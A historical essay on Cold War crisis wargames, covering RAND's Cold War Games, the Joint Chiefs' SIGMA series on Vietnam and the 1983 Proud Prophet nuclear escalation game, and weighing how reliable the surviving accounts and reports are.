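# Cold War nuclear escalation wargames: the SIGMA series and Proud Prophet 1983

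## How was a Cold War crisis game played?

In a politico-military game, teams of officials play the governments in an international crisis and make decisions about both diplomacy and the use of force. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ran a series of these games on Southeast Asia under the code name SIGMA. There were ten between 1962 and 1967, according to *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion on the series. Proud Prophet, played in June 1983, was a much larger game about war with the Soviet Union. According to participants, limited nuclear strikes in that game escalated into general nuclear war.

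Players faced the same problem in a guerrilla war in Vietnam as in a nuclear war between alliances, though the two have little in common militarily. They had to judge whether a government can raise force in measured steps and keep control of the result. In Vietnam this approach was called graduated pressure, a plan to increase military force on North Vietnam little by little until it stopped supporting the war in the South. The later counterpart was limited nuclear war, in which nuclear use would be restricted in number, yield or targets to end a war without a general exchange. Both plans depend on a guess about how the adversary will answer each step, and a game lets planners test that guess against a live opponent who is free to answer differently.

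### From RAND to the Pentagon

Military war games go back to 1824, when a Prussian lieutenant, von Reisswitz, devised one. *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a textbook for the US Naval War College, describes a long dispute among users of the games over how an umpire should decide outcomes. Under the "rigid" method, he looks up losses in tables and rolls dice. Under the "free" method, he relies on his own judgement. The rigid games were slow (one American officer complained that learning the leading set of rules took as much work as learning a foreign language), while the quality of the free games depended on the umpire. The free method had an obvious advantage in games that included diplomacy, since no table gives the effect of a threatening note.

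The quarrel came up again in the mid-1950s at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Two of its divisions built rival political games, both called the Cold War Game. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reconstructed the two from RAND's archives. In the mathematicians' version, the players jointly managed nineteen countries with simplified economies that traded five commodities. Under a fixed damage table, the target of a hydrogen bomb attack lost half its capital and 30 per cent of its population in the basic case. Players used nuclear weapons several times. In one session, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, running an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries.

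RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and designed a game with no fixed list of moves. Area specialists played governments as they judged those governments would behave, but the American team could try any strategy it thought best. Each team wrote down its move, dated it, and gave it to a referee, who could reject it as infeasible and decide how much of it the other side found out. A separate group called "Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as a famine or the death of a leader. At the end everyone discussed the strategies. RAND played this version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last game took a month, and its players included three State Department diplomats. No team used a nuclear weapon in any of the four games.

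Emery attributes the difference to realism, which he thinks made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions. He may be right, and the players reported feeling crushing responsibility. But the comparison rests on a handful of plays that involved different people, rules and crises. In one of the social scientists' rounds, the Soviet team chose a peaceful foreign policy and avoided sensational moves, so the Americans had much less reason to use nuclear weapons.

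The social scientists' format was the one that spread. W. P. Davison, a RAND researcher, took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, turned it into short crisis games for serving officials. His best-known game dealt with Berlin. According to the Hoover Institution, it was played at Camp David, the presidential retreat, in September 1961, just after construction of the Berlin Wall began. A catalogue entry titled *SIGMA I-62 Final Report* appears to describe this game. It describes two teams of about four people each, from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House, making four moves between 8 and 11 September. The title must be a cataloguing error, since the SIGMA game of 1962 began with Laos.

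According to McHugh, the Joint Chiefs' own gaming office started work in early 1961 as the Joint War Games Control Group and grew into the Joint War Games Agency two years later. Officers from all the services staffed it and took turns as its chief. For most joint games the Agency borrowed the facilities and people of the individual services, but it ran certain politico-military games itself, in the Pentagon. In a memorandum filed with *Liaison with Joint War Games Agency* (White, 1965), a CIA official called these politico-military games "essentially gamed estimates of potential critical world situations" and distinguished them from command post exercises, which test whether a headquarters can carry out its procedures.

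The code names follow a loose system. SIGMA I-64 was the first SIGMA game of 1964 and SIGMA II-64 the second. SIGMA stood for Southeast Asia, but Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, calls the choice of letters arbitrary. BETA I-67 and II-67, which ran side by side in the spring of 1967, dealt with American and Soviet strategic weapons, especially missile defence, according to the catalogue entry for the *SIGMA II-67 and BETA I Game Report*. The Joint War Games Agency did not always follow this pattern. Its *Quarterly Activities Bulletin No. 3* (1966) covers NU I and II-66 and EPSILON I-65, which fit the pattern, but also MU-66, which has no sequence number, and OLYMPIAD-66, which has neither a sequence number nor a Greek letter.

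### One cycle of play

The format of SIGMA I-64, for example, is on record. The game ran from 6 to 9 April 1964. The catalogue description of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Game Outline* gives its purpose as testing the strategies then under discussion for an escalating conflict in Vietnam. The game had two moves and three teams of about 15 players each. It used free adjudication, meaning that the umpires, called Control in this and all such games, ruled by judgement. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, and Yellow played communist China. The organisers dropped Yellow from SIGMA II-64 that autumn.

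Well before the players met, the Agency's staff began writing a scenario with help from the departments concerned. The scenario was a believable chain of events that ended in a crisis and left each government with a decision to make. Players also received a fact book of background information. Each team then discussed the situation separately from its own government's point of view, chose a course of action, and sent Control a written message listing its military and political steps.

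Control read the messages together, decided what had happened as a result, and wrote a new situation. It gave each team the intelligence its side would plausibly have had, then moved the date forward, and the teams began again. A whole game usually covered two to four months of imagined time, so in a game of two moves a single decision had to represent weeks of policy. According to McHugh, a typical game lasted about four to six days. It ended with a critique, in which the players met to argue over what they had done, and the Agency later sent them the scenario and messages for further study.

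Most of the people whose views mattered could not spare four days, so the Agency split each side into two teams. A working-level team of no more than about six people did the detailed thinking and drafted the moves. It conferred each day with a senior team, whose members had little time for the game. (The 15 players a side in SIGMA I-64 presumably include both teams.) Helms (1964), in *War Games*, a letter to General Maxwell Taylor, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that John McCone, the director of the CIA, expected to join Taylor on the "Blue Senior Policy Team" and that the CIA was sending other staff to the remaining teams.

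Some games were played without senior officials. The players in SIGMA II-65, which ran from 26 to 30 July 1965 and had three moves, ranged from lieutenant colonels to major generals, with civilians of similar rank. Senior officials later watched a video summary and discussed it, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. In SIGMA I-66, a senior-level game, the senior players and the other group held separate critiques. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* includes a transcript of the senior critique but only extracts from the other. A cabinet-level player could therefore take part in a game, or learn about it afterwards, without hearing the arguments that produced the moves.

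Control had a great deal of power. The standard warning about such power is the Japanese navy's game of its coming attack on Midway, played in the spring of 1942. According to McHugh, an umpire following the rules found that American aircraft had sunk two Japanese carriers, but the admiral in charge cut the sinkings to one and then let the sunken ship take part in the next phase. Control had even more discretion in a politico-military game, because it also played every country without a team of its own.

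Control's interventions could change how a game ended. Averch and Lavin's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964) reports on three RAND games about imaginary crises in Europe. In one of them, Red learned that a key smaller country was wavering in its loyalties and told Control that it was ready to accept Blue's terms. The crisis might have ended there, but Control, which was playing the smaller country, changed that country's behaviour so that the game could go on.

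### The levels of nuclear war

Much of the argument in these games, and even more of it in Proud Prophet, was about which weapons a government could use without causing further escalation. Planners sorted nuclear weapons into three levels by target. Tactical weapons were artillery shells and short-range missiles for use against troops near the front. Theatre weapons were for targets across a region, such as airfields and supply lines in Central Europe. Strategic weapons were for the adversary's homeland and main forces, and included intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

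Labels such as "tactical" and "theatre" describe a weapon's role and are only a rough guide to its explosive power. Some tactical warheads were more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The labels also depend on which side is using them. The Americans considered a missile fired from West Germany at the western Soviet Union a theatre weapon, but the Soviets would have seen it as a strike on their homeland.

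NATO built its doctrine on the idea that a war could pass through such levels in order. Flexible response, which the alliance adopted in 1967 (MC 14/3), had three stages. In the first, direct defence, NATO would try to stop an attack at the level of fighting the attacker had chosen, with conventional forces if the attack was conventional. If that failed, the alliance would turn to deliberate escalation, raising the intensity or widening the area of the war while trying to keep it under control. It might open another front (horizontal escalation), fire a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or strike selected military targets with a few nuclear weapons. The last stage, general nuclear response, meant a massive strike by the alliance's strategic forces. The scheme depends on the middle stage, because deliberate escalation works only if the other side takes a limited strike as a reason to stop.

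### What a game can and cannot show

RAND's European games, played before NATO adopted that doctrine, had already raised doubts about its central idea. The Blue teams argued about escalation more than about anything else. Some players wanted what Averch and Lavin call continuous escalation, in which a government adds the smallest possible increment to what it is already doing. They argued that small steps would test the adversary's intentions at little risk and leave other small steps available if the first ones failed. Small steps would also raise the adversary's stake in the quarrel as little as possible and give it more chances to back down.

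The other camp objected that small steps are predictable. Red had the stronger local forces in all three crises and could match each increment as it came. This camp therefore wanted large jumps, so that Red could not calculate the risk of going on, but such jumps were hard to make credible. In these scenarios each side could absorb a nuclear first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return, so a very large jump would frighten Red only if Red believed that Blue was prepared to act irrationally.

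The Blue team compromised by planning to take small steps first and large ones if those failed. This put too little pressure on the Red team early in the game and too much later. Red mostly responded in kind, so it didn't have to predict Blue's next move. Blue took these matching responses as evidence that small steps were useless and switched to large ones, although Red had been willing throughout to settle for minor political gains.

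Opposing teams produce combinations of moves that neither side intended and that a planner writing both sides' moves alone would be unlikely to think of. Games also reveal practical needs that nobody had listed. Players in the European games kept calling for a sudden, very large increase in supplies to the crisis area, and for military means that did not exist and that the armed forces would have had to improvise. Averch and Lavin point out that the usual calculations, which match weapons to a fixed list of targets, do not reveal such needs. In the social scientists' game at RAND, the peaceful Soviet policy surprised the other players because it set the NATO governments quarrelling over whether their weapons and plans for a war in Europe still made sense.

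Wargames cannot establish how likely any of this is in reality. Some of the escalation in the European games came from the rules. The two sides could communicate only through notes that Control screened, with no private talks between ambassadors, so a note without a military move behind it tended to look like weakness. Averch and Lavin thought that a real crisis in Europe might escalate as far, though perhaps more slowly, but they offered this as a judgement and said that their games were not a means of prediction.

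More realistic rules would not have produced probabilities either. The scenario writers started every game in a crisis, so the results could not show how often crises occur. The Red team were Americans guessing how foreign leaders would think. Each play also followed only one of many possible paths, and Control chose the direction at several points. Even if ten games had all ended in nuclear war, they would have shown ten ways it could happen, but no one could have used them to calculate the odds in a real crisis.

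## What did the games of the 1960s find about Vietnam and nuclear use?

The first SIGMA game took place in February 1962, three years before American combat units landed in Vietnam. It opened with a crisis in Laos and moved on to Vietnam as the teams escalated. Blue relied on bombing and small increases in force and reached a stalemate. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the Red team describing its strategy: "our objective was to win even though it might take years". Red thought Blue only wanted to avoid losing. The lesson was that American troops who entered such a conflict "will be there for some time".

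This difference in aims gave Red an advantage that extra American force did not remove. Red could count each year it survived as progress, while Blue spent money, took casualties and lost public support. The 1962 players also gave some thought to whether a communist victory in one country would lead to communist victories in neighbouring ones. After that, the scenario writers mostly took this "domino theory" for granted, as Schneider told the Hoover Institution panel. Players in the later games compared ways of fighting for South Vietnam and had little opportunity to ask whether the country was worth a war.

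### The game of April 1964

The SIGMA I-64 scenario began on 15 June 1964, when the enemy captured an American airman and exposed the secret American role in the war. Publicity mattered a good deal in the rest of the game. On the game's 22 July, the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in peasant dress and addressed the United Nations in fluent English. He showed photographs of civilians killed by American bombs, some of them faked, and the American team, Blue, had to decide how to respond.

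The case against bombing rested largely on how little the Viet Cong needed from the North: about 15 tons of supplies a day, which six ordinary 2½-ton army trucks could carry. Even very effective raids on roads and bridges would let that much through. Schneider and Ganz also quote the game director's view, from 1964, that North Vietnam could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment". They present this as a verdict on American bombing, but the director's sentence goes on to specify the punishment that South Vietnam could deliver at the time by air and commando raid, so it is weaker evidence about an American campaign than the supply figure.

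The April report also warned that the plan would need strong backing from Congress and the public. North Vietnam's help to the Viet Cong was covert and hard to prove, so an open American attack could look like the start of the war.

William Sullivan, who chaired the government's working group on Vietnam, played on the Red team. Schneider thinks that John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, did too, although published lists of players put him on Blue. She suggests that a RAND study of the Viet Cong influenced the play, since several Red players had helped to commission it or had heard its results. The study drew on interviews with about 145 prisoners and defectors and concluded that the insurgents were cohesive and highly motivated. But according to Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in the region, Washington heard these findings only after Congress had authorised force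 in August 1964, which makes it unlikely that they influenced the April game.

### SIGMA II-64, move by move

The second game of 1964 ran from 8 to 17 September. Historians often describe it as a test of a theory by Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning. Rostow argued that bombing only had to destroy North Vietnam's willingness to keep supporting the insurgency, not its ability to do so. Schneider is unsure whether the organisers had this theory in mind, but their questions fit it. They wanted to know whether bombing would reduce the North's support for the Viet Cong and whether it would help the South.

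The Joint Chiefs' own staff probably designed and ran Sigma II-64, though some histories credit RAND. The *Sigma II-64 final report* names the staff's Joint War Games Agency as its author, and the Agency covered the game along with others of its own in its February 1966 quarterly bulletin.

Blue's players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; John McCone of the CIA; and General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force. Ray Cline, McCone's deputy, and General Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff, played on Red. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, played Ho Chi Minh.

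Play began on an imaginary 12 April 1965. Blue ordered a partial mobilisation and sent an infantry division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam, three more divisions to Thailand, and two carrier groups to the area. Red avoided a direct fight and worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government and turn Thailand against the Americans, while the Viet Cong shelled the airfields used by American aircraft. A Chinese division moved into North Vietnam and three others went on alert.

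Blue answered by calling up six more divisions and taking over civilian ships and aircraft to carry them. Its bombers then attacked the North, and Control ruled that they had destroyed every target on the list given to the players. Red strengthened its air defences and publicised the horrors of the raids.

Blue escalated at the next session, mining Haiphong harbour, the North's main port, and bombing airfields, bridges, concrete works and the country's only machine tool plant, but men and supplies kept moving south. In late May of the game year, Red's forces overran an American battalion near Tchepone in Laos. By the end, Blue was planning amphibious landings in North Vietnam and strikes on selected targets in China, and American troops faced a Chinese division in northern Laos.

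The game's Pacific commander asked for authority to use tactical nuclear weapons in an extreme case and was refused. Red then leaked to the world's press that the Americans were considering nuclear use, which damaged Blue politically even though it had not used any nuclear weapons. In the last session the Blue players disagreed over using nuclear weapons against targets in China, including its nuclear facilities. (China tested its first bomb a month after the game.) Control had ruled out nuclear use in the first session, and it had also barred Chinese troops from joining the fighting on Red's side, although the organisers took the danger of Chinese entry seriously.

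The bombing failed in the game because North Vietnam had little that bombing could destroy. Most of its people farmed, and its technical goods came from abroad. The raids also seemed likely to harden its resolve. Graduated pressure works only if the adversary can still save something valuable by giving in. Once Blue had destroyed the whole target list, it had few threats left against North Vietnam, which may be why its plans turned towards invasion and China.

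Control judged how much damage the North could bear, and Schneider thinks it made "the right hunch". Red's choice of moves is better evidence, because no rule required the Red players to attack airfields and allied governments instead of fighting American troops directly.

Mark Moyar, another historian on the Hoover Institution panel, objects that the SIGMA players mostly examined graduated pressure and neglected the main alternatives, a heavy blow at the outset and an invasion of the North. LeMay wanted the heavy blow, an attack on more than ninety targets in 16 days. Moyar points out that Hanoi agreed to peace after the heavy bombing of 1972. But the agreement left North Vietnamese troops in the South, so it is poor evidence that an early heavy blow would have made Hanoi give up the war. Moyar has a stronger case about what the 1964 players learned about bombing, because they saw what happened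 when Blue worked through its whole target list in stages, but nobody tried attacking all the targets at once.

### From escalation to negotiation, 1965 to 1967

Little is known about SIGMA I-65, played in May 1965. SIGMA II-65, played that July, again dealt with bombing and China, and its results cast doubt on a strategy of wearing the enemy down. The 1966 games were about ending the war. The scenario for SIGMA I-66 pitted Blue against an unusually weak North Vietnam that was short of food and military strength and willing to de-escalate, yet 100,000 Viet Cong were still in the South at the end. Blue and Control argued over when bombing might lead to a truce, and Control thought American public opinion might matter more than Blue allowed. In SIGMA II-66, Ho Chi Minh secretly offered peace in return for an end to the bombing, an American withdrawal and free elections, and the Viet Cong won.

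SIGMA I-67 and SIGMA II-67 ran side by side in November and December 1967, with more than a hundred participants. In both, Hanoi offered talks in January 1968 and Blue stopped bombing the North on 2 February. The Red team in SIGMA I-67 had secret instructions to exploit the talks, and it used the bombing pause to rebuild roads and move troops south. "We had no good faith whatsoever", one player said afterwards. In SIGMA II-67 Red was in real military trouble, and the sides got as far as agreeing on internationally supervised elections. Blue did not know which kind of opponent it faced. Players from both games thought that even a token American withdrawal would create pressure for a complete one.

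### How prophetic were they?

The Hoover Institution credits the SIGMA games with accurately predicting when the United States would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang. Some of the matches are close, but the closest mostly come from the scenarios, which the staff wrote before play began.

| In the game | Game date | In reality | Real date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy captures a US airman | 15 June 1964 | Capture of a US Navy pilot in Laos | 6 June 1964 | Scenario |
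| Marines go to Da Nang | 26 February 1965 | Marines land there | 8 March 1965 | Scenario |
| US air strikes on the North | 2 April 1965 | Sustained bombing begins | 2 March 1965 | Probably scenario |
| Riots, and calls for South Vietnam's leader, General Khanh, to resign | 1 April 1965 | Riots; Khanh leaves the country | November 1964; February 1965 | Scenario |
| Viet Cong shell US airfields | April 1965 | Attack on Bien Hoa | 1 November 1964 | Play |
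| Blue mines Haiphong | April 1965 | US mines Haiphong | May 1972 | Play |
| Red overruns a US battalion near Tchepone | 24 May 1965 | South Vietnamese troops suffer heavy losses there | 1971 | Play |

The scenario's Da Nang date was only ten days off, and shared plans could explain the close match. The staff who wrote the scenario worked in the Pentagon, close to the officers drafting the plans for Vietnam, and Blue's opening moves closely followed existing contingency plans. If President Johnson drew on the same plans, the dates could have matched without any foresight. The timing was also not hard to guess. Johnson wanted to keep Vietnam quiet until the election of November 1964, so early 1965 was the obvious time for the war to grow.

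By the summer of 1965 the players were barely ahead of events. A Blue proposal to send about 250,000 more troops, which appears to come from SIGMA II-65, is dated 26 July. Johnson had already held his main meetings on the troop decision on 21 and 22 July, and he announced his decision on 28 July.

The moves made during play match later events less closely. The real operation at Tchepone came six years after the game and involved a different army, and Haiphong was mined under a different president. The attacks on airfields are a better match. Red used them to counter American air power with few resources, and the Viet Cong did the same less than two months after the game.

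The games' failed predictions get less attention than their successful ones. The scenario for both games of late 1967 has a truce for Tet, the lunar new year, in force on 2 February 1968, with the North looking for a way to negotiate, but the communists launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam at the end of January. If the scenario's landing at Da Nang counts as a successful prediction, this has to count as a failure. The broader forecasts were more accurate. Players and umpires repeatedly and correctly expected that bombing would not stop the infiltration, that the war would drag on, and that support for it at home would weaken.

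### The game of 1963

The most famous prediction, that half a million American troops would be stuck in Vietnam and people would riot against the draft at home, is usually attributed to SIGMA I-63. It comes from the memoirs of William Sullivan, who remembered playing in a game that ended in an imaginary 1970. However, the Agency's bulletin of February 1966 reportedly lists SIGMA I-63 as cancelled and gives its planned subject as Indonesia and Malaysia. Schneider gives its planned date as 31 October 1963 but has found no record that it was played. The usual total of ten SIGMA games seems to include it, so the number played was probably nine.

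Sullivan probably had another game in mind, since he took part in SIGMA I-62 and again in 1964. Some histories attribute the figure of 500,000 troops to SIGMA I-64, while the Hoover Institution attributes it to the series in general. The forecast may be genuine, and American troop strength did approach that level by the end of 1967. But an ending in 1970 is hard to reconcile with a game as short as SIGMA I-64. Until someone traces the number to a particular final report, it remains a recollection published long after the war.

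### Berlin, Cuba and nuclear restraint

North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, so Blue's restraint there is only a partial guide to a crisis between nuclear powers. The Pentagon also gamed such crises. The review *SIGMA I-62 Reflections on the JCS-ISA Cold War Games of 1962* summarises a Berlin game, EPSILON I-62, and includes a move-by-move reconstruction headed "Cuba, Fall 1962", presumably of the missile crisis. (ISA was the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs.) Neither case concerns Southeast Asia, despite the review's title.

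McNaughton, who had taken part in Thomas Schelling's games, was an official in that office during the Cuban crisis. He remarked at the time that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". This is good evidence that the games felt realistic to someone who had experienced both, but it doesn't show whether officials would make the same choices in a game as in a real crisis.

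Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used the declassified records of such games to study why players held back from nuclear attack. The sample covers 26 American politico-military games from 1958 to 1972, against both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents. Pauly sorted the players' stated reasons into five groups. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that fear of retaliation or escalation ("deterrence") appears in 12 games, and the view that nuclear weapons were not militarily useful or necessary ("practicality") in nine. Concern for reputation appears in eight. Players raised ethical objections in only three games and objected to setting a precedent in only one.

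Officials in these games seldom talked about nuclear weapons as forbidden. Ludvik takes this as evidence against a strong "nuclear taboo", the theory that leaders reject nuclear use because they feel it is wrong, whatever its advantages. That may go too far, because an officer who finds a strike repugnant can still argue against it on military grounds, which are more likely to persuade other officers.

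Ludvik's main criticism is that the records cannot show whether three of the five reasons for not using nuclear weapons, including concern for reputation, would have been enough on their own. Those three always appear alongside another reason, whereas deterrence is the only reason given in five games and practicality is the only one in SIGMA I-64.

He also wants to know more about the crises in the games. Pauly's appendix describes one game, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". If Soviet troops were putting down unrest inside their own bloc, as they did in Hungary in 1956, NATO would probably have stayed out, and there would be no nuclear restraint to explain.

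About a quarter of the coding decisions seem debatable to Ludvik. In EPSILON 72, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and nobody would promise that a nuclear strike would not escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence, though the first of these points concerns practicality. In DETEX, the designers made small tactical weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the American players still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly coded this as ambiguous, but Ludvik would accept coding it as practicality. Recoding such cases would change the balance between the two leading reasons but would hardly strengthen the ethical explanation.

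Officials were also much more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Surveys of the public may therefore be a poor guide to what leaders would do. But the umpires enforced some of the officials' caution, which makes it harder to measure. In SIGMA II-64, the umpires, called Control, forbade nuclear use while the Blue team was still arguing about it, so we cannot tell from the game what those players would have decided.

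## What happened in Proud Prophet, and how reliable is the account?

Proud Prophet let the players decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both sides used them. In SIGMA II-64, nineteen years earlier, the umpires had ruled the weapons out before the players could make that decision. The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted version of the official report on Proud Prophet, so most of what outsiders know about the play comes from two people who were there: Phillip Karber, the defence analyst who created the game, and Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who watched it as its official chronicler.

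Frank Jones (2026), a former Pentagon official, pieced the story together in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a War Room article for the US Army War College. He relied mainly on Bracken's book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), a 2022 interview with Karber, and a magazine article by journalist William Langewiesche.

### Too many plans for one war

When Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the Soviet Union had been building up its nuclear and conventional forces for about two decades. His advisers disagreed about how to fight it. Some favoured launch on warning, or firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Others wanted to fire a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, to fight a limited nuclear war, or to destroy the Soviet leadership and its communications in a "decapitation" strike. Conventional proposals included a US response to an attack in Europe by hitting Soviet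 bases in the Far East, a NATO advance into Eastern Europe that would recruit Polish and Czech troops on the way, and a second front opened by China.

Most of these plans depended on how others would react. General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office compared American and Soviet military strength, suggested that Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, form a group to examine the plans. Weinberger chose Karber to run it. The group, called the Strategic Concepts Development Center, worked at the National Defense University in Washington, and Karber reported directly to Weinberger and the chairman. Its members included civilians and officers from each of the armed services, but the services were not to interfere in its work, an idea many generals disliked.

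Jones credits the idea of a game to Thomas Schelling, who had run crisis games for officials in the early 1960s. Schelling had wanted to hold a superpower crisis exercise under President Kennedy, but Robert McNamara, then secretary of defence, opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling met Weinberger and General Jones to propose a game that would test the existing war plans under pressure, with both of them taking part. He thought senior leaders were badly unprepared for the decisions those plans would require.

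Weinberger agreed, on condition that nobody knew he was playing. He expected people to behave differently if they knew he was making the decisions, and he worried that a leak would alarm the Soviets at an already tense time. Karber therefore played Weinberger, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, played General John Vessey, who had succeeded General Jones as chairman. Each morning Karber went to the Pentagon or telephoned, told Weinberger and Vessey how the war was going, and discussed with them what to do next. General Wheeler had already played in SIGMA II-64 as chairman, so some accounts are wrong, at least about the chairman, to call this the first war game in which a secretary of defence and a chairman took part.

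### Twelve days of play

Preparations for Proud Prophet took a year and a half. The designers wrote scenarios and rules, ran a test simulation, and held a separate game about mobilising industry. More than 200 people then took part in Proud Prophet itself. They came from the armed services and their reserves, the main military commands, the CIA and the State Department. Secure links connected the players in Washington with command posts around the world.

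The game took 12 days of play over seven weeks. Some accounts date its opening to 2 May 1983, while Jones dates the start of the fighting to 13 June. If both dates are right, the players spent most of the seven weeks on the lead-up to war.

Proud Prophet ran in real time, so its players had about as long to make a decision as they would have had in a war. In the SIGMA games, by contrast, a move stood for weeks of policy. The Blue team used NATO's actual doctrine, flexible response, and a modified but realistic version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war. The Red team, mostly Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts, used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Schelling directed Control.

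### From Bonn to general nuclear war

The war began with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to establish that the Soviets were responsible, then moved its forces into defensive positions along the whole West German border. The Warsaw Pact attacked, and the line held, though only just in the north, towards the Netherlands and Belgium. The Soviets then used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases so that fewer aircraft could take off to attack their tanks.

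When Warsaw Pact troops began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. This was the deliberate escalation that flexible response called for once direct defence had failed. Red fired its own nuclear weapons to keep reinforcements in NATO's rear from reaching the battle.

The shells stabilised the front but did not end the fighting. With neither army able to advance, the outcome depended on which could bring up more troops and supplies. That probably explains why the next strikes went deeper. Both sides moved up to theatre weapons and hit ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Western and Central Europe. The damage was especially heavy in Poland, which lay on the Soviet supply route to Germany.

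According to Bracken's book, Blue's limited strikes were supposed to bring the Soviet leaders to their senses and make them accept a ceasefire, but the Red players took them as an attack on their country, its way of life and its honour, and retaliated. Red could see how many warheads Blue had used, but could infer little from that about how many more Blue was prepared to use.

Blue and Red each tried to supply the missing information by explaining their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. A promise of restraint is easy to send, and a government preparing a much larger strike would have every reason to send the same one. Red's written strategy also recommended using truces and peace talks to regroup and to deceive the enemy, as the Red team in SIGMA I-67 had done during the bombing pause. A Blue player who knew anything about how American experts saw Soviet strategy would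 have had reason to be suspicious.

The two sides next used strategic weapons against military targets, a policy known as counterforce. Jones names the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, a city of several hundred thousand people. Ports and air bases are often in or beside cities, so the strikes also killed huge numbers of civilians. The government under attack then had to guess from the damage whether its enemy had meant to spare the city. By this stage Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, and the war had spread to Alaska, Hawaii and America's allies in Asia.

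The only stage left in NATO's doctrine was general nuclear response, which could extend to cities and industry, and Weinberger ordered it. Jones thinks decision-makers followed doctrine without questioning where it would lead. The design of the game probably encouraged this, since the stand-ins worked through real checklists of prescribed options under time pressure. The next step was always available and already had official approval. To stop, the players would have had to work out terms the other side might accept, during a nuclear exchange in which neither side believed the other's messages.

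Bracken gives the death toll as half a billion, with at least as many people dying later of radiation and starvation. It is not entirely clear which strikes this figure covers, but it presumably includes the general exchange that followed Weinberger's final order. According to Jones, the continental United States and the European Soviet Union were still untouched when Weinberger gave that order. Western Europe and Poland together had fewer than 400 million people in 1983. "Untouched" is not quite accurate, since Baltiysk and Kaliningrad were in the European Soviet Union.

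### What the official report contains

The National Defense University completed its after-action report in January 1984, and the Defense Department released part of it in December 2012. The released version omits the course of play and most of the findings. A disclaimer describes the conclusions as tentative.

The game's surviving objectives stress mobilisation and conventional options, and nobody would guess its reported ending from them. Players were to practise making decisions while a threat was growing but still ambiguous, learn what might trigger a war, explore the risks and benefits of conventional escalation, and look for chances to end the fighting. The participating agencies fit these aims. They included the Department of Transportation, the Coast Guard and the commands responsible for military airlift and sealift, whose job would be to move an army across the Atlantic.

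Nuclear war may therefore have been only one part of a broader exercise, and the part people remembered. The released text is also consistent with censors having removed the nuclear objectives, since they would most want to protect nuclear plans.

The report also includes Red's strategic plan. Its goals were to keep the Communist Party in power, defend the Soviet homeland, hold on to Eastern Europe and expand Soviet control where an opportunity arose. Much of its advice is cautious: avoid a war on two fronts, be patient, accept a compromise and use it as the basis for new demands. But Red's planners also believed the forces available at the outset could decide a war, especially now that nuclear weapons existed. These instructions could have given the team reasons either to settle or to strike hard. The plan does not explain why Red kept escalating, and the messages that might explain it remain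 secret.

Jones quotes one sentence from the report that directly supports the witnesses. According to that sentence, signals one side considers simple and clear are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". The sentence does not identify the signals, so it cannot confirm any particular exchange.

| Part of the account | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| More than 200 players; 12 days of play over seven weeks | After-action report |
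| Objectives, participating agencies and Red's strategic plan | After-action report |
| Difficulty of reading the other side's signals | After-action report, quoted by Jones |
| Weinberger's and Vessey's secret participation | Bracken and Karber |
| Sequence of attacks, from Bonn to the general response | Karber's interview and Langewiesche's article, retold by Jones |
| Red's reaction to the limited strikes | Bracken |
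| Half a billion dead | Bracken |

### Karber and Bracken as witnesses

Karber was closer to the decisions than anyone except Weinberger and Vessey, which makes his account valuable but hard to check. Most players did not know that Weinberger was involved, so the claim that Weinberger personally ordered the use of the nuclear shells, and later the general response, depends on Karber and very few other people. Weinberger, Vessey and Schelling have all died.

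Karber gave his interview 39 years after the game, and as its creator he has a reason to present it as important. He was still involved in wargaming in 2017, when the Warsaw Security Forum's *Dr. Phillip Karber in Poland to participate in Hegemon War Game* announced him as the special guest at a simulated battle on NATO's eastern flank.

Bracken had no war plan to defend, and his job let him move freely between the teams and record his impressions of both. His book came out 29 years later. He strongly believes in games but distrusts their official write-ups. In *Game Changer*, the book's opening chapter, which Macmillan published online, he argues that people give their most candid views over coffee and lunch, and that the best insights get watered down when participants return to thinking as members of their departments. If he is right, even an uncensored report on Proud Prophet would leave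 out some of what mattered.

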